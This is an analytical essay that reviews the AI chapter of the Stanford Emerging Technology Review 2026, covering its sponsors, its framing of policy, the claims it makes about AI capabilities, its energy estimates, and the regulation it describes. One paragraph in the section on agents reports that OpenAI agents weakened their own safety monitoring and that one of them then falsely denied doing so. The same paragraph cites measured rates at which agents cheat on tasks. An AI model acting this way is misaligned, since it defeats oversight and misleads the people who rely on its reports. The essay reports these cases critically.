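# The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's Chapter on Artificial Intelligence and Its Framing of Policy

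## What is the chapter, who writes it, and does it recommend policies?

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR) is a Stanford University report that surveys ten technologies for American policymakers and business leaders. Its first chapter covers artificial intelligence (AI), a term the computer scientist John McCarthy coined in 1955 for "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines." The next nine chapters cover biotechnology, cryptography, energy, materials science, neuroscience, quantum technologies, robotics, semiconductors and space. Two closing chapters discuss all ten technologies together, one covering their shared themes and the other their uses in policy areas such as national security and health. The executive summary of *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* says these ten were chosen because Stanford has deep expertise in them and because they cover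 many of the technologies that the White House and other parts of the US government regard as critical. Three editions have appeared, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, each with a chapter on AI. The 2026 AI chapter is thirteen pages long, excluding notes, and assumes no technical background.

### Sponsors and people

Three Stanford bodies produce SETR: the Hoover Institution, the School of Engineering and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Hoover, a public-policy research centre on the campus, houses the project in its Technology Policy Accelerator, a programme on technology and geopolitics. Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more*, written by a reporter who attended a press day there in December 2023, describes Hoover as the "mainstream-conservative think tank leading the effort." HAI publishes the AI Index, an annual statistical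 report from which the chapter takes several of its figures. HAI is a recent addition to the credits. Hoover named only itself and the School of Engineering as partners when it announced the 2025 edition.

The idea for the review came from Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state who directs Hoover. According to Axios, she gathered professors from across the campus at a series of lunches and then a dinner at her house. Her model was the early nuclear age, when scientists and policy experts worked together on the dangers of the new weapons. She announced the publication at a Hoover symposium in 2022. The College Fix reported her promise that "expert scientists" would drive it and "not just" policy scholars. The first report came out in November 2023. None followed in 2024, because the Stanford Emerging Technology Review team held production until a new administration had taken office,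 putting its government audience's schedule ahead of the pace of the science.

Rice chairs SETR with Jennifer Widom, a computer scientist and dean of the School of Engineering, and Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies and leads the Technology Policy Accelerator. The economist John Taylor was also a co-chair through the 2025 edition. Herbert Lin, the director and editor in chief, trained as a physicist, worked on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee in the late 1980s, and then directed studies of information technology and public policy at the National Academies for more than two decades. Martin Giles is managing editor.

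Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on computer vision, has been the faculty adviser for AI in all three editions and is also co-director of HAI. The staff page of the Hoover Institution's *Technology Policy Accelerator* lists Zegart as an associate director of HAI, and two of SETR's affiliated faculty, Mykel Kochenderfer and Rob Reich, are senior fellows at HAI. Because of this overlap, agreement between SETR and HAI counts for less than agreement between independent sources would. The chapter's notes also cite an HAI handout for its working definition of intelligence and a paper Li co-wrote for its example of cameras and sensors that monitor hospital patients.

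Some of the people involved in SETR also have ties to companies with an interest in its subject. Rice sits on the board of C3.ai, an AI software company, according to her biography on the website of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Thomas Siebel, listed there as C3.ai's chairman and chief executive, is on SETR's advisory board, as are Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Futures, and the technology investor Mary Meeker. Zegart is a director of Kratos, a defence contractor. These ties are public, and nothing suggests that they changed the chapter, but they are relevant when the same people write that American technological leadership matters.

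### How a chapter comes together

A tenured professor leads the review of each field and gives seminars to other faculty, invited discussants and members of the advisory board. More than a dozen postdoctoral scholars and undergraduate assistants interview faculty across the university and draft background material. The Hoover Institution's original plan for the review also called for the professors on SETR's faculty council to collect feedback on the accuracy of articles before publication. These expert checks come largely from within Stanford and its circle of advisers.

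Less is public about who drafted the AI text. The Review's contributors' page lists Anka Reuel as the fellow for artificial intelligence in 2024–25. It shows no AI fellow for 2023–24 and has no list for 2025–26. It also names eleven student research assistants, but not the chapter each worked on. Li's share is unclear too, because "faculty adviser" may cover anything from writing to reviewing. It would be a mistake to assume she wrote every sentence.

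All ten technology chapters follow the same order. Each begins with an overview of basic concepts, followed by sections on recent key developments, what lies ahead ("Over the Horizon"), and policy issues. In the AI chapter, the policy headings are the future of work, governance and regulation, national security and geopolitics, export controls, military use, talent, and copyright. A short glossary follows.

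The AI chapter of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives its time of writing as September 2025, in a passage on copyright lawsuits. The full report came out in January 2026, and its copyright page refers to updates through December 2025, but the AI chapter kept its September date. It is therefore safest to read the chapter as a picture of the field in autumn 2025, about fifteen months old by December 2026. The chapter's file on the Review's website has 9 January 2026 in its name. A corrected executive summary followed in February 2026, but its passage on AI is identical to January's.

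### The basic vocabulary

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The result is a model. During training, the computer adjusts the model's parameters until the model performs its task well. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review compares these parameters to billions of adjustable knobs. Most parameters are weights, numbers that set how strongly one part of the model affects another. Inference is using the trained model to answer a new question. Both training and inference use compute, or processing power. In the chapter's glossary, compute is measured in chips and energy, but researchers more often count arithmetic operations.

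An older machine-learning model typically did one job, such as sorting fish by size. A foundation model learns from broad data and can adapt to many jobs. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what is likely to come next. In the chapter's example, "thank you" occurs far more often than "thank zebras," so an LLM asked for a thank-you note is unlikely to write "thank zebras." An LLM reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context length is the number of tokens it can handle at one time. Generative AI is the broader term for systems that produce new text, images, sound or video. A multimodal model works with several of these at once.

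A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, which makes inference more expensive. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. For example, it might read a calendar, find a free hour and send the invitations. A hallucination is an output that sounds plausible but is false. Scaling laws are observed patterns in how models improve as developers add data, parameters and compute, possibly with diminishing returns. Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real data. Distillation compresses a large model into a smaller, faster one.

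Who may use a model depends on how its developer releases it. The developer of a closed-source model keeps the weights, code and data private and gives customers access through a channel it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but may keep the training data private. An open-source model, in the chapter's strict usage, also includes its code and data. This distinction matters for policy because a company can cut off a customer's access to a closed model but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

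The glossary has nine entries but omits three terms common in debates about AI policy. A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable models. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, a threat to humanity's survival or future.

### Informing without recommending

In their foreword to the 2026 edition, co-chairs Rice, Widom and Zegart say they deliberately offer "no specific policy recommendations." They write that Washington is "littered with reports" whose recommendations were forgotten or overtaken by events, and they see plenty of opinions but little expert insight based on research. They want a reference that successive generations of policymakers can use, and they describe its mission as "informing, not advocating." Individual professors remain free to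 advocate under their own names, and some do. The co-chairs also call SETR "a view from Stanford, not *the* view from Stanford," and warn that faculty who worked on it may not agree with everything in it.

The policy is a sensible one for a document that must be useful to both parties and survive a change of government. It is also narrower than it sounds. The same foreword sets out three observations that guide the whole project:

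- American leadership in innovation matters, for the country's own economy and security and because it matters whether democracies or autocracies lead the world's technology.
- Universities are essential to American innovation, and their role is at risk, chiefly for want of federal money for basic research.
- Stanford, at the centre of Silicon Valley, has a vantage point that policymakers need.

The claim about leadership contains a value judgement, and accepting it has many consequences for policy. The co-chairs have an interest in the claim about universities because it comes from a university, though that does not make it wrong, and they support it with evidence. Rice has also been open about her own conclusions. Axios reported that at the 2023 press day she cautioned against regulating too soon and against placing limits on technologies that adversaries would not place on themselves.

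A report that recommends no policies can still settle most of a policy question by determining what readers regard as a problem, partly through its choice of topics. The AI chapter has policy headings for copyright and talent but none for catastrophic risk, and a congressional aide who learns the subject from those headings will come away with the same list of concerns.

Stanford University's AI chapter sets two passages in large type. One says that present-day agents "face major limitations," and the other that the resources needed to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, far exceed what any reasonably sized group of top US research universities could obtain. Someone who only skims the chapter will learn that agents do not work very well yet and that universities cannot keep up. Both may be fair readings of the evidence in September 2025, but many other points in the chapter's thirteen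 pages could have been emphasized instead.

The chapter's wording can also imply a policy. The section on talent opens by saying that the United States "is eating its seed corn," a farmer's phrase for consuming this year what one needs to plant the next. The underlying facts concern where new AI researchers take jobs, and one could describe them neutrally as a movement of skilled people from universities into companies. The metaphor adds the judgment that this movement is unwise and implies that more researchers should stay in universities.

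Other parts of the report come even closer to recommending policy. A takeaway on biotechnology in Stanford University's executive summary warns of what the United States risks "absent swift and ambitious actions." Another says that future progress in materials science "requires new funding mechanisms." Both are phrased as descriptions but are in effect recommendations. The AI takeaways are milder, though one calls sizeable national compute resources a critical lever of geopolitical influence.

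The chapter is selective, as every survey must be, but that does not make it propaganda. Its writers treat some disputes even-handedly. On state AI laws, for instance, they present the advocates' case that states serve as laboratories for policy and the critics' case that a patchwork of rules hampers interstate commerce, without taking a side. The promise in the foreword is best taken literally, because SETR has a point of view even though it contains no list of things to do.

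### From the campus to the Capitol

John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who sits on the advisory board, warned at the start that an annual report would not be enough for policymakers to keep up. SETR has therefore become mainly a teaching programme that also publishes a report. According to its co-chairs, in the year before the 2026 edition its experts briefed senior people in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies. They also ran multi-day "boot camps" for congressional staff, some on AI alone, and held roundtables for chief executives, journalists, and state and local leaders.

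The 2026 edition launched at the US Capitol on 28 January with Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania. According to the Hoover Institution, Rice told the audience that the report "is not about policy recommendations" and that a better understanding of the technologies would lead to better policy. She also argued that leadership in them "needs to be with the United States of America."

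There is little evidence that any of this changes policy. The record of briefings and boot camps comes from SETR's own sponsors and shows activity and access, but Hoover's announcements do not connect SETR to any particular law, regulation or budget decision. At the launch, McCormick said that continued American leadership depends on the right choices about regulation, talent, immigration and funding for basic research. That list is close to the foreword's, but he may have held this view long before he read the report.

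Widom's remarks at the same event are better evidence of demand. She recalled that when she began discussing SETR with officials in Washington two years earlier, about a third of their questions were about AI. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said, and she urged the audience to read the chapter on biotechnology as well.

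## What does the chapter say AI can do and where it fails, and is it still right?

The Stanford chapter's basic explanation of AI for officials is its account of foundation models. One such model can do many jobs because of what the chapter calls transfer learning, in which what the model learned in one context helps it in another. A developer can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on a small, selected set of examples. GPT-4, the chapter's example of scale, was trained on about 10 trillion words, or 100 million books. The patterns a model learns are spread across billions or trillions of parameters, so nobody can read a fact from a single parameter.

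This explanation still holds. The chapter also sensibly divides models into closed, open-weight and open-source, though it does not always follow these categories. Its passage on geopolitics calls the releases of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, open-source. DeepSeek publishes its weights but not its training data, so these releases are open-weight by the chapter's definition.

The examples have dated faster. The chapter names Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well-known closed models, but newer models have since overtaken both. Its "present-day examples" of AI are older still. The claim that AI can cut lawyers' time on contract review by as much as 60% comes from a March 2017 *New York Times* article, and the stroke-detection system qualified for Medicare payment in 2020. These are real achievements, but they are the work of single-purpose systems and show readers little of what a foundation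 model can do.

### Predicting the next word

The chapter describes a language model as a predictor of likely words and illustrates this with "thank you" and "thank zebras." The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "thank," the probability is high for "you" and almost zero for "zebras." Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the computer compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to raise that token's probability.

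This description of the mechanism is correct, but it leaves out a second stage of training that accounts for much of the recent progress. In this stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A model trained this way still produces one token at a time, but it has been trained to give correct answers as well as to predict likely words.

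On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. No such proof existed in any training text, so a reader who infers from "thank zebras" that language models can only recombine familiar phrases will be badly wrong.

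The chapter also warns against reading a mind into fluent prose, saying that these models do not think or feel "like humans do." That qualifier makes the claim much weaker than a flat denial. The chapter gives no source or argument for it, and the mathematical results do not settle it, since a system could prove theorems without feeling anything.

### Exam scores and real work

The chapter reports that language models beat the median human score on an obstetrics and gynaecology exam, on tests of divergent thinking, and on the LSAT, the GRE and several Advanced Placement exams. It cautions that a model may pass a test without mastering the skill it is meant to measure, and calls the design of valid tests an open research problem.

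Evidence from late 2026 supports this caution. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. The top two models averaged 65%. The researchers give several reasons why benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, overstate what models can do. For example, test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

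*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but the gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is what one would expect from the chapter's warning. The results also show that the models can already do much of the work, which a reader would hardly guess from the chapter.

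### Seven failings

The chapter lists seven weaknesses of current AI:

- **Explainability:** AI systems generally cannot explain their reasoning or identify the data behind it.
- **Bias:** a model trained on skewed data reproduces the skew, as when a facial recognition system trained mainly on one ethnic group does poorly on others.
- **Vulnerability to attack:** changes to a few pixels, invisible to a person, can make a model take a stop sign for a yield sign.
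- **Deepfakes:** AI can produce realistic but fake audio and video.
- **Privacy:** a model may reveal personal information from its training data.
- **Overtrust:** people grow complacent about a tool they know well.
- **Hallucination:** a model may give plausible but false answers.

All seven remain real problems, but the entry on explainability needs qualifying. Reasoning models now write out their steps, and chatbots that search the web can link to the pages they used. Neither the steps nor the links prove how the model arrived at its answer, so a doctor who needs to know why it gave that answer still has a problem, though not the same one as with a system that gives no explanation.

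The entry on deepfakes improved between editions, as its emphasis was updated to reflect new evidence. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described faked audio before an election in Slovakia and robocalls imitating President Biden's voice. The 2026 edition instead reports that deepfakes disrupted the 2024 US elections less than many had feared, and that cruder fakes were more common.

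The chapter's example of hallucination is a Stanford professor who asked an AI model in September 2024 to list ten of her publications. Five were real, and the model invented the other five, with convincing titles and summaries. When she pointed out that the last two were hallucinations, the model supplied two new ones. The example is a fair illustration of the mechanism, since an invented title can be as probable a string of words as a real one. But it is a single conversation with an unnamed model, so it doesn't show how often models hallucinate.

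By November 2026, made-up answers had become less typical of the best models. After using Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations." That is one experienced user's impression. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of their October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. That figure is not purely a hallucination rate, because it includes outdated answers, but those can also send a voter to the wrong polling place. The warning still holds, but the professor's experience is no longer a good guide to how a leading model usually fails.

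### The study of insecure code

The chapter's only experimental example is about overtrust. It cites "a recent study" in which developers with AI coding assistants wrote less secure code and believed it was more secure. The study is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022). They first posted it in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and presented it at a conference a year later. All four authors were at Stanford, and one of them, Dan Boneh, wrote the Review's 2025 chapter on cryptography.

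They randomly assigned 33 of the 47 participants to work with an AI assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. Two-thirds were undergraduates and only 15% were professionals, so "developers" is a loose description of the group. The analysis covered five tasks, including encrypting text, signing a message and adding an entry to a database.

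On four of the five tasks, the group with the assistant produced secure answers less often. On the message-signing task, one of the 33 people with the assistant (3%) gave a secure answer, against three of the 14 without it (21%). In the database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code that let an attacker insert commands, against 7% of the others. Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed. Across all the tasks, after adjusting for experience and training, the effect had a p-value of 0.056. This means that if the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5.6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold.

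On every task, participants who had the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the insecure answers.

Other research from the period supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment with C code in which people using AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs. It also reports that a 2023 replication of an earlier test found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%. The review describes another hazard that combines hallucination with overtrust, in which an assistant invents the name of a software package, an attacker registers that name, and a trusting developer installs the attacker's package.

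The chapter's general lesson about complacency is reasonable, but the study behind it tested mostly students on a system several generations old. It cannot show how secure code written with a 2026 assistant is. The 2025 edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review called the study "recent", which was already a stretch.

### Agents

The chapter identifies three major limitations of AI agents: memory, reliability and interoperability. An agent's context length is too short for many long tasks, and the agent carries little from one session to the next. Agents can also fail by gradually turning from their original objective to less relevant ones (goal drift), repeating the same steps without getting anywhere (infinite loops), or using up their computing power or memory, for instance through endless retries (resource exhaustion). Finally, most agents cannot communicate smoothly with other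 agents or outside systems.

The best test of the claims about memory and reliability comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, called the model's time horizon. It was about an hour in March 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that it was about five hours when the chapter came out in January 2026, and that a newer model had reached roughly 12 hours by early March, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

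An agent that forgot what it was doing could not finish work of that length, so the chapter's statement about memory is out of date for software tasks. Reliability is harder to judge, because succeeding half the time is not good enough for work such as payroll. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections of METR's results with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the projected task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times what Google reports. Those ratios concern extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, but they suggest that the tasks AI can complete reliably are much shorter in messy office work. Models also did poorly in METR's own tests of judgement. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

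The chapter's list of reliability failures also misses the kind that caused the most concern in 2026, in which an agent pursues its goal by breaking the rules. The chapter lists goal drift and infinite loops, where an agent wanders from its task or gets stuck. OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The company suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the rates range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A manager who watches only for drift will not catch this cheating,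 because the agent is still pursuing its assigned goal.

The chapter partly answers its own concern about interoperability. It notes that Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to files, tools and data, in November 2024, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have adopted it. The protocol addresses connections to outside systems more than connections to other agents. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's short web version drops the qualification and refers to agents' "inability to communicate with each other," which was too strong even when it was published.

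### Efficiency and scale

The chapter says progress in AI is shifting from models that need ever more resources towards more efficient use of resources. One method it describes is lower precision, which means storing each number with fewer bits to save memory and energy. This makes each calculation less accurate, but the errors tend to average out over a vast number of calculations.

The gains in efficiency are very large. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Yet spending on scale has not slowed to match. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. As computation gets cheaper, developers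 do more of it. The chapter is right that efficiency matters more than it did, but it wrongly presents this as a turn away from size.

### The energy figures

The chapter estimates that training GPT-4 took 50 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. That is about as much as 4,500 average American households use in a year, at about 11,000 kilowatt-hours each. The arithmetic is right, but the footnote is wrong because it cites a December 2022 article on ChatGPT's carbon footprint, published three months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

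The number is plausible. Farrow (2025), in *Why Do LLMs Use So Much Energy?*, repeats a calculation from leaked data: 25,000 chips fill 3,125 servers, and each server draws 6.5 kilowatts. That comes to about 44 million kWh over 90 days, or about 49 million over the 100 days in the chapter. Newer models need far more. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 310 million kWh, about six times the GPT-4 figure and enough to power some 28,000 homes for a year.

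The chapter puts ChatGPT's energy use at 2 watt-hours (Wh) per query, with "hundreds of millions" of queries a day. At 200 million queries a day, a figure that Businessworld's *Daily ChatGPT's energy consumption 17000 times more than average US household* attributes to *The New Yorker*, the total is 400 million Wh, or 400,000 kWh, a day, which is consistent with the chapter's "few hundred thousand."

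The chapter's figure of 2 Wh per query comes from a 2023 article by Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen, which Riyo Analytics' *ChatGPT's electricity consumption* (2023) reproduces. Ludvigsen had no data from OpenAI and started from BLOOM, a research model of similar size that had used 914 kWh over 18 days to answer 230,768 queries, or 3.96 Wh each. Ludvigsen guessed that ChatGPT would need less, because a busy service can process queries in batches, and calculated three cases: the same energy as BLOOM, three-quarters of it, and half. The chapter uses the lowest of these estimates, 1.98 Wh, rounded up. Ludvigsen warned of "great uncertainties" in the estimates.

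Better estimates were available before the chapter was finished in September 2025. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published in early 2025, calculates about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It assumes a 500-token answer, which takes one chip roughly a second to produce, and includes power for servers and cooling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average query in 2025. The two figures agree, though BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* points out that Altman did not explain what counts as an average query or whether his figure includes cooling. Mytton's *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* raises similar questions, including which model Altman meant.

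The chapter's figure is thus about six or seven times too high for an ordinary question. The chapter compares it with 0.3 Wh for a Google search, but the newer estimates suggest that a short ChatGPT exchange and a search use about the same amount of energy. The footnote's claim that all sources fall "in the range of a few watt-hours" was already wrong when the edition appeared.

Long or difficult queries use more energy. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 Wh for an input the length of a magazine article and almost 40 Wh for one of 200 pages. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026), an unsigned document from August, gives a median of 3.91 Wh for reasoning queries with answers of about 5,000 tokens. The chapter is therefore right that reasoning models have increased the energy used for inference, and no single per-query figure applies to all queries.

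The chapter's daily energy total is still about right. Epoch AI cites a billion ChatGPT messages a day, which at 0.3 Wh each come to 300,000 kWh. The chapter's figure for energy per query was too high and its number of queries was too low, so the two errors nearly cancelled.

### An introduction meant to last

A fair defense of the chapter is that it was written to explain AI to newcomers and to stay useful for years. Such a text should teach what a parameter is and why models hallucinate, and leave ranking this month's models to others. It should also err on the side of caution, because an official who expects too little of AI agents may do less harm than one who lets them manage the accounts.

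Much of this defence is persuasive, and the passages on foundation models, exam scores and most of the seven failings support it. Its second half is weaker, because an official who thinks agents can barely manage a calendar may also fail to prepare for what they can do. The defence also doesn't cover the specific details, which have dated worst: the named models, the "present-day" agents, the energy figures and the "recent" study. The 2025 edition already included the energy figures and the study, and dating each would have kept them accurate in 2026.

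## What does it tell policymakers about safety, regulation, compute and talent?

Each edition of the AI chapter opens with three key takeaways. The first two, on AI's importance and the many ways it can fail, have hardly changed since 2023, but the third has covered a new subject each time.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's policy focus shifted from existential risk in 2023 to the politics of regulation in 2025 and international competition over rules in 2026. The 2023 edition reported "substantial debate among AI experts" over whether AI endangers humanity in the long term and whether its present weaknesses matter more. The 2025 edition said that AI researchers and companies would strongly oppose mandatory rules, "even those to stave off catastrophic risks," while voluntary self-governance was more likely to win support. The 2026 takeaway is that nations are competing to set global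 rules and standards, with national compute and international frameworks as sources of influence.

### Existential risk leaves the chapter

The 2023 chapter described a debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, including learning. One side argued that because AGI would run on a computer, it would probably learn faster than people and soon outstrip them. In May 2023 a number of senior researchers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Critics replied that improbable doomsday scenarios distract from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and that governments should deal with those harms.

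The 2025 edition kept the heading and the reply but replaced the extinction statement with a dispute over whether current models show the first "sparks" of AGI. It said there was no substantial evidence that they do. This made the discussion lopsided, because it included the objection to doomsday scenarios but not the views of anyone who feared one.

The 2026 chapter has no passage on the subject. Its military coverage is also narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which discussed the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI and reported that the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The 2026 edition covers only the military uses of AI, the money going into them and the danger of falling behind Russia and China. In the foreword, however, Stanford University's co-chairs call scientific cooperation with China essential for reducing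 shared dangers, including AI-related disasters in nuclear command and control.

None of the three chapters explains these changes. The 2026 foreword explains why quantum technologies gained a chapter and lasers lost theirs, but gives no reason for this cut. There is a case for the cut, since thirteen pages cannot cover everything and the 2023 passage rested more on declarations than on research results. But the chapter still reports that the European Union and 28 nations agreed to manage the risks of highly capable AI models, and an official who reads this won't learn what the gravest of those risks might be.

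### Federal policy and the states

The chapter covers federal policy briefly. It reports that President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, issued his own to remove barriers to American leadership, and launched an AI Action Plan to speed up innovation and build infrastructure. The chapter dates the plan to August 2025, but its endnote cites a White House announcement of 23 July. It also argues that the plan fits badly with proposals to cut research funding.

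The 2026 chapter refers only to "restrictions and requirements" and does not explain what the revoked order required, so its readers cannot judge what the country gave up or gained. According to the 2025 edition, developers of advanced models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health had to tell the government when they were training one. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a system fail.

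Congress has debated AI policy since then but settled little. In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal would override state AI laws for three years. Later that month, a House committee approved a bill to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members added a duty to assess trends in AI that does AI research on its own, according to the House Science Committee's record. By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, did not expect them to do so quickly. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until safeguards passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric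 heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

The states have moved faster. The chapter's table of "selected" state actions has three entries. Colorado's law requires developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination. Texas prohibits AI systems used for behavioural manipulation, discrimination or deepfakes. The California entry refers to more than fifteen bills but names only one, on disclosing training data. The provisions the table describes all concern everyday harms to consumers and citizens. It omits California's SB 53, which covers the most capable models and took effect in January 2026, the month the report came out.

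### Testing the 2025 forecast

The 2025 takeaway was a forecast, and the chapter gave evidence for both parts of it. In September 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of advanced models civilly liable for catastrophic harms unless they had taken certain precautions. Opponents objected to the bill's technical definition of an advanced model, to the burden on start-ups and academics, and to holding developers responsible for what others build. Meanwhile, sixteen AI organisations had voluntarily committed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risks.

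Three states have since adopted mandatory rules. California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

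These laws do not refute the forecast, which predicted opposition to regulation but not its defeat. A legislature can pass a bill over fierce lobbying or with the industry's support, so we can't tell from the vote alone whether the industry opposed it. The sharp contrast between mandatory and voluntary rules has held up poorly, because publishing a safety framework was a voluntary commitment in 2024 and is now a legal duty in California. A congressional aide who concluded from the 2025 takeaway that only self-governance was practical would have misjudged the next two years.

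### Europe and the summits

The European Union also combines legal duties with a code of practice. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a data profile, and places duties on high-risk systems and foundation models. Thirteen independent experts, with input from nearly a thousand participants, then wrote a code covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Following the code gives developers a recognised way to meet parts of their legal duties with less risk of enforcement. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains this well, and its 2026 account is fuller than the 2025 one, which came out before the code was finished.

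The chapter describes how the focus of international AI summits has changed. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced a declaration on managing risk and led Britain and the United States to set up government safety institutes. The 2024 Seoul summit added the aim of making national rules compatible. The 2025 summit in France put more weight on innovation and industrial adoption. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes.

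Earlier editions also gave a general view on regulation, which the 2026 chapter does not. The 2023 edition said in large type that research on foundational AI is "difficult if not impossible to regulate," because other countries would continue regardless. The 2025 edition limited the difficulty to agreements across borders, especially between adversaries. Both editions said specific applications were easier to regulate, since health care, finance and law already have regulators. An obvious weakness in the argument about other countries is that a country that cannot stop research abroad can still impose conditions on companies that sell within its borders, as the EU does.

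### China and export controls

The 2026 chapter describes two national strategies. American companies push the technical frontier, while China spreads existing AI through schools, factories and government offices, hoping to gain lasting advantages at home and abroad. China's freely downloadable models speed up adoption worldwide and, in the chapter's words, "undermine US containment efforts."

Export controls are meant to slow a rival by denying it advanced chips and hence compute. The chapter says they may become less effective because anyone can download a published model without repeating the training that produced it, and because more efficient training methods get more out of the chips a rival already has. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's chapter on shared themes likewise concludes that national monopolies on technology are increasingly hard to maintain. Policymakers can therefore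 restrain competitors, speed up innovation at home and the adoption of American products abroad, or attempt both.

The chapter is right to qualify this argument with "may." Efficient methods spread to both sides, so a country with many more chips can use them too and stay ahead. Controls that fail to keep a rival from building a good model might still limit how many copies it can run. The chapter doesn't discuss either point or estimate how much the controls have slowed China.

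The chapter's latest news on chip exports is from August 2025, when Trump and Xi Jinping were reportedly considering a deal to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China and pay 15% of the revenue to the US government. Such a deal would replace a ban with something closer to a tax.

### What a university can afford

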